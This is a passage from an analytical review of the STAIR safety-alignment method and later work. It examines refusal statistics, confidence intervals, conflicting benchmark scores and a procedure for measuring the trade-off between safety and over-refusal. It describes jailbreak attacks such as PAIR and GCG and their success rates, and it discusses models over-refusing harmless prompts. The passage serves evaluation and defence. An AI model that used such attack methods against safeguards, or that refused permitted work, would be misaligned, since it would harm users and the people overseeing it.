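Some of the differences in STAIR's results amount to only a few prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 219 prompts from WildChat, so Llama's refusal rates of 68.95 and 69.86 per cent after the second and third rounds correspond to 151 and 153 refusals. The 95 per cent margin of error on the third-round rate is about 6 percentage points either way. But the rise from 105 refusals in the original model to 153 is far too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

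None of Qwen's WildChat figures for the three rounds (65.19, 67.90 and 80.56 per cent) corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 219. Some prompts may be missing from the counts, but the paper doesn't mention any.

StrongReject has 313 prompts, according to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026). If Zhang and colleagues used all of them, the margin of error on Llama's final score is at most 0.04, much smaller than STAIR's lead of 0.15 over SACPO. The mathematics test has 1,319 problems, according to *TERM* (2026), so its margin of error is about 1.8 points. Llama's gain of 2.0 points and Qwen's loss of 1.7 are therefore weak evidence of any change in mathematical ability.

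These margins reflect only the choice of prompts. Retraining the same model on the data in a different random order would also change the scores, but the STAIR paper reports no repeated runs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained each model three times. For one of its models, the success rate of an attack called GCG was 13.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a single run could easily have given 8 or 19 per cent.

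AlpacaEval has a further problem. As mentioned earlier, the conference version of the STAIR paper gives two different scores for the same Llama models.

| Llama model | Main results | Tables added for the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 31.21% | 30.02% |
| After one round | 34.48% | 32.86% |
| After three rounds | 38.66% | 35.96% |

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The higher figures were already in the preprint, and the lower ones appear only in experiments added later. The StrongReject scores for these models are identical to four decimal places in both sets. The researchers most likely reran AlpacaEval for the new experiments, with a changed judge or different settings, and reused the StrongReject scores. The self-improvement rounds add 7.5 points by the higher figures and 5.9 by the lower ones, so both sets show a gain, but its exact size is uncertain. The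 original Llama has no score in the later set.

### Other models and later tests

A model can reason well and still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. It solved 91 per cent of the mathematics problems, more than STAIR's 88, but refused only 26 per cent of XSTest's harmful prompts. They then trained it to reason about written safety policies, following OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*. Its refusals rose to 78 per cent, and its StrongReject score against PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a request, rose from 0.30 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for STAIR. The comparison with OpenAI's method is rough because the researchers left out its reinforcement learning.

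Zhang and colleagues also compared STAIR with commercial models on StrongReject. Averaged over two jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored 0.38, Gemini 1.5 scored 0.66 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.94, compared with 0.88 for STAIR without search. The commercial models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The comparison also omits helpfulness, so it doesn't measure the trade-off. The researchers left out OpenAI's o1 because they kept receiving warnings about jailbreak attempts, and a score for the model alone would not include that protection.

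Later papers use STAIR as a point of comparison. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), for instance, compares it with other methods on safety and utility. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) discuss STAIR but take a different approach. Their model drafts a summary of its answer out of the user's sight, then checks the draft against safety policies. They argue that a disguised request is easier to recognise from the answer it would produce. They report that the method reaches the *Pareto frontier* of safety and over-refusal in a comparison with 13 defences, meaning that none of the others does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The frontier covers only the models tested, so other settings of the same 13 methods might do better.

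The safety of two methods is easier to compare when both give useful answers at the same rate. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model complied with 81.0 and 80.0 per cent of harmless requests. The first produced unsafe reasoning 7.6 per cent of the time and the second 24.8 per cent. Because their compliance rates were so similar, a different balance between caution and helpfulness probably does not explain the gap.

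### A measuring procedure

Measuring the trade-off properly requires at least five kinds of prompt: plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and harmless requests in the form of a jailbreak. The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and the 300 test prompts in OKTest are of the fourth kind. An example of the fifth is a role-play about a negotiator who wants shorter meetings. If a test leaves out this kind, a model could score well by refusing every role-play. Cao and colleagues included more than 29,000 prompts of this kind in their training data.

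The judge should have played no part in the search or training, since the model may have learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes. For similar reasons, *STAR-S* (2026) uses outside models to grade both safety and over-refusal. The judge should record harm and refusal separately, because a reply can be safe without being a refusal, such as a supportive reply to someone who mentions self-harm. People should check a sample of verdicts, especially on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, where *CourtGuard* expects most disagreements to occur.

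The next step is to trace the frontier by training with several weights. For STAIR, changing the share of safety prompts would probably be more informative than changing the reward formula, since the formulas tested so far differ very little in practice. Testing five shares with three training runs each would take almost 19 days, at 30 hours per run on eight processors. The competing methods also need to be trained with several weights. If one method's curve lies above another's over the whole range, it has shifted the frontier. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much safety the developer wants.

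A version that requires less compute keeps the trained model fixed and varies the weights at answer time. The program generates several answers to each prompt, scores them separately for safety and helpfulness, and selects one under each setting of the weights. This measures the frontier for search but not for training.

Every figure needs a confidence interval. If a model refuses 10 per cent of 250 harmless prompts, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points; with 100 prompts, it is about 6. A tester would need nearly 700 prompts for each model, or fewer if both models answer the same prompts, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in over-refusal from 10 to 15 per cent. Variation between training runs should be reported separately.

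The tester should also sample several answers to each prompt at the temperature users will get. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, which gives one answer per prompt. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) averages eight answers when it measures reasoning but uses only one for safety. An attacker can keep trying, and a request that produces a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts. Even 20 safe answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. For rarer failures, *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to look for unsafe outputs that ordinary sampling misses and weights them by their probability.

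Finally, the attacks have to adapt to the model under test. Testing with a fixed list of jailbreaks shows only whether the model resists the ones on the list, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they reran PAIR against each trained model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* did rerun its adaptive attacks. On LLaMA-3-8B, its method cut the success rate of GCG from 23.6 to 10.4 per cent, but its result against PAIR was within one standard deviation of the result for ordinary preference training.

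If a system searches at answer time, attacks on it should be tested with the search running. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) ran the PAIR attack against two small models with a form of best-of-N. Training had already reduced the attack's success rate from 88 to 68 per cent on one model and from 68 to 18 per cent on the other. Adding best-of-N lowered the rate to 66 per cent on the first model and left it at 18 per cent on the second.
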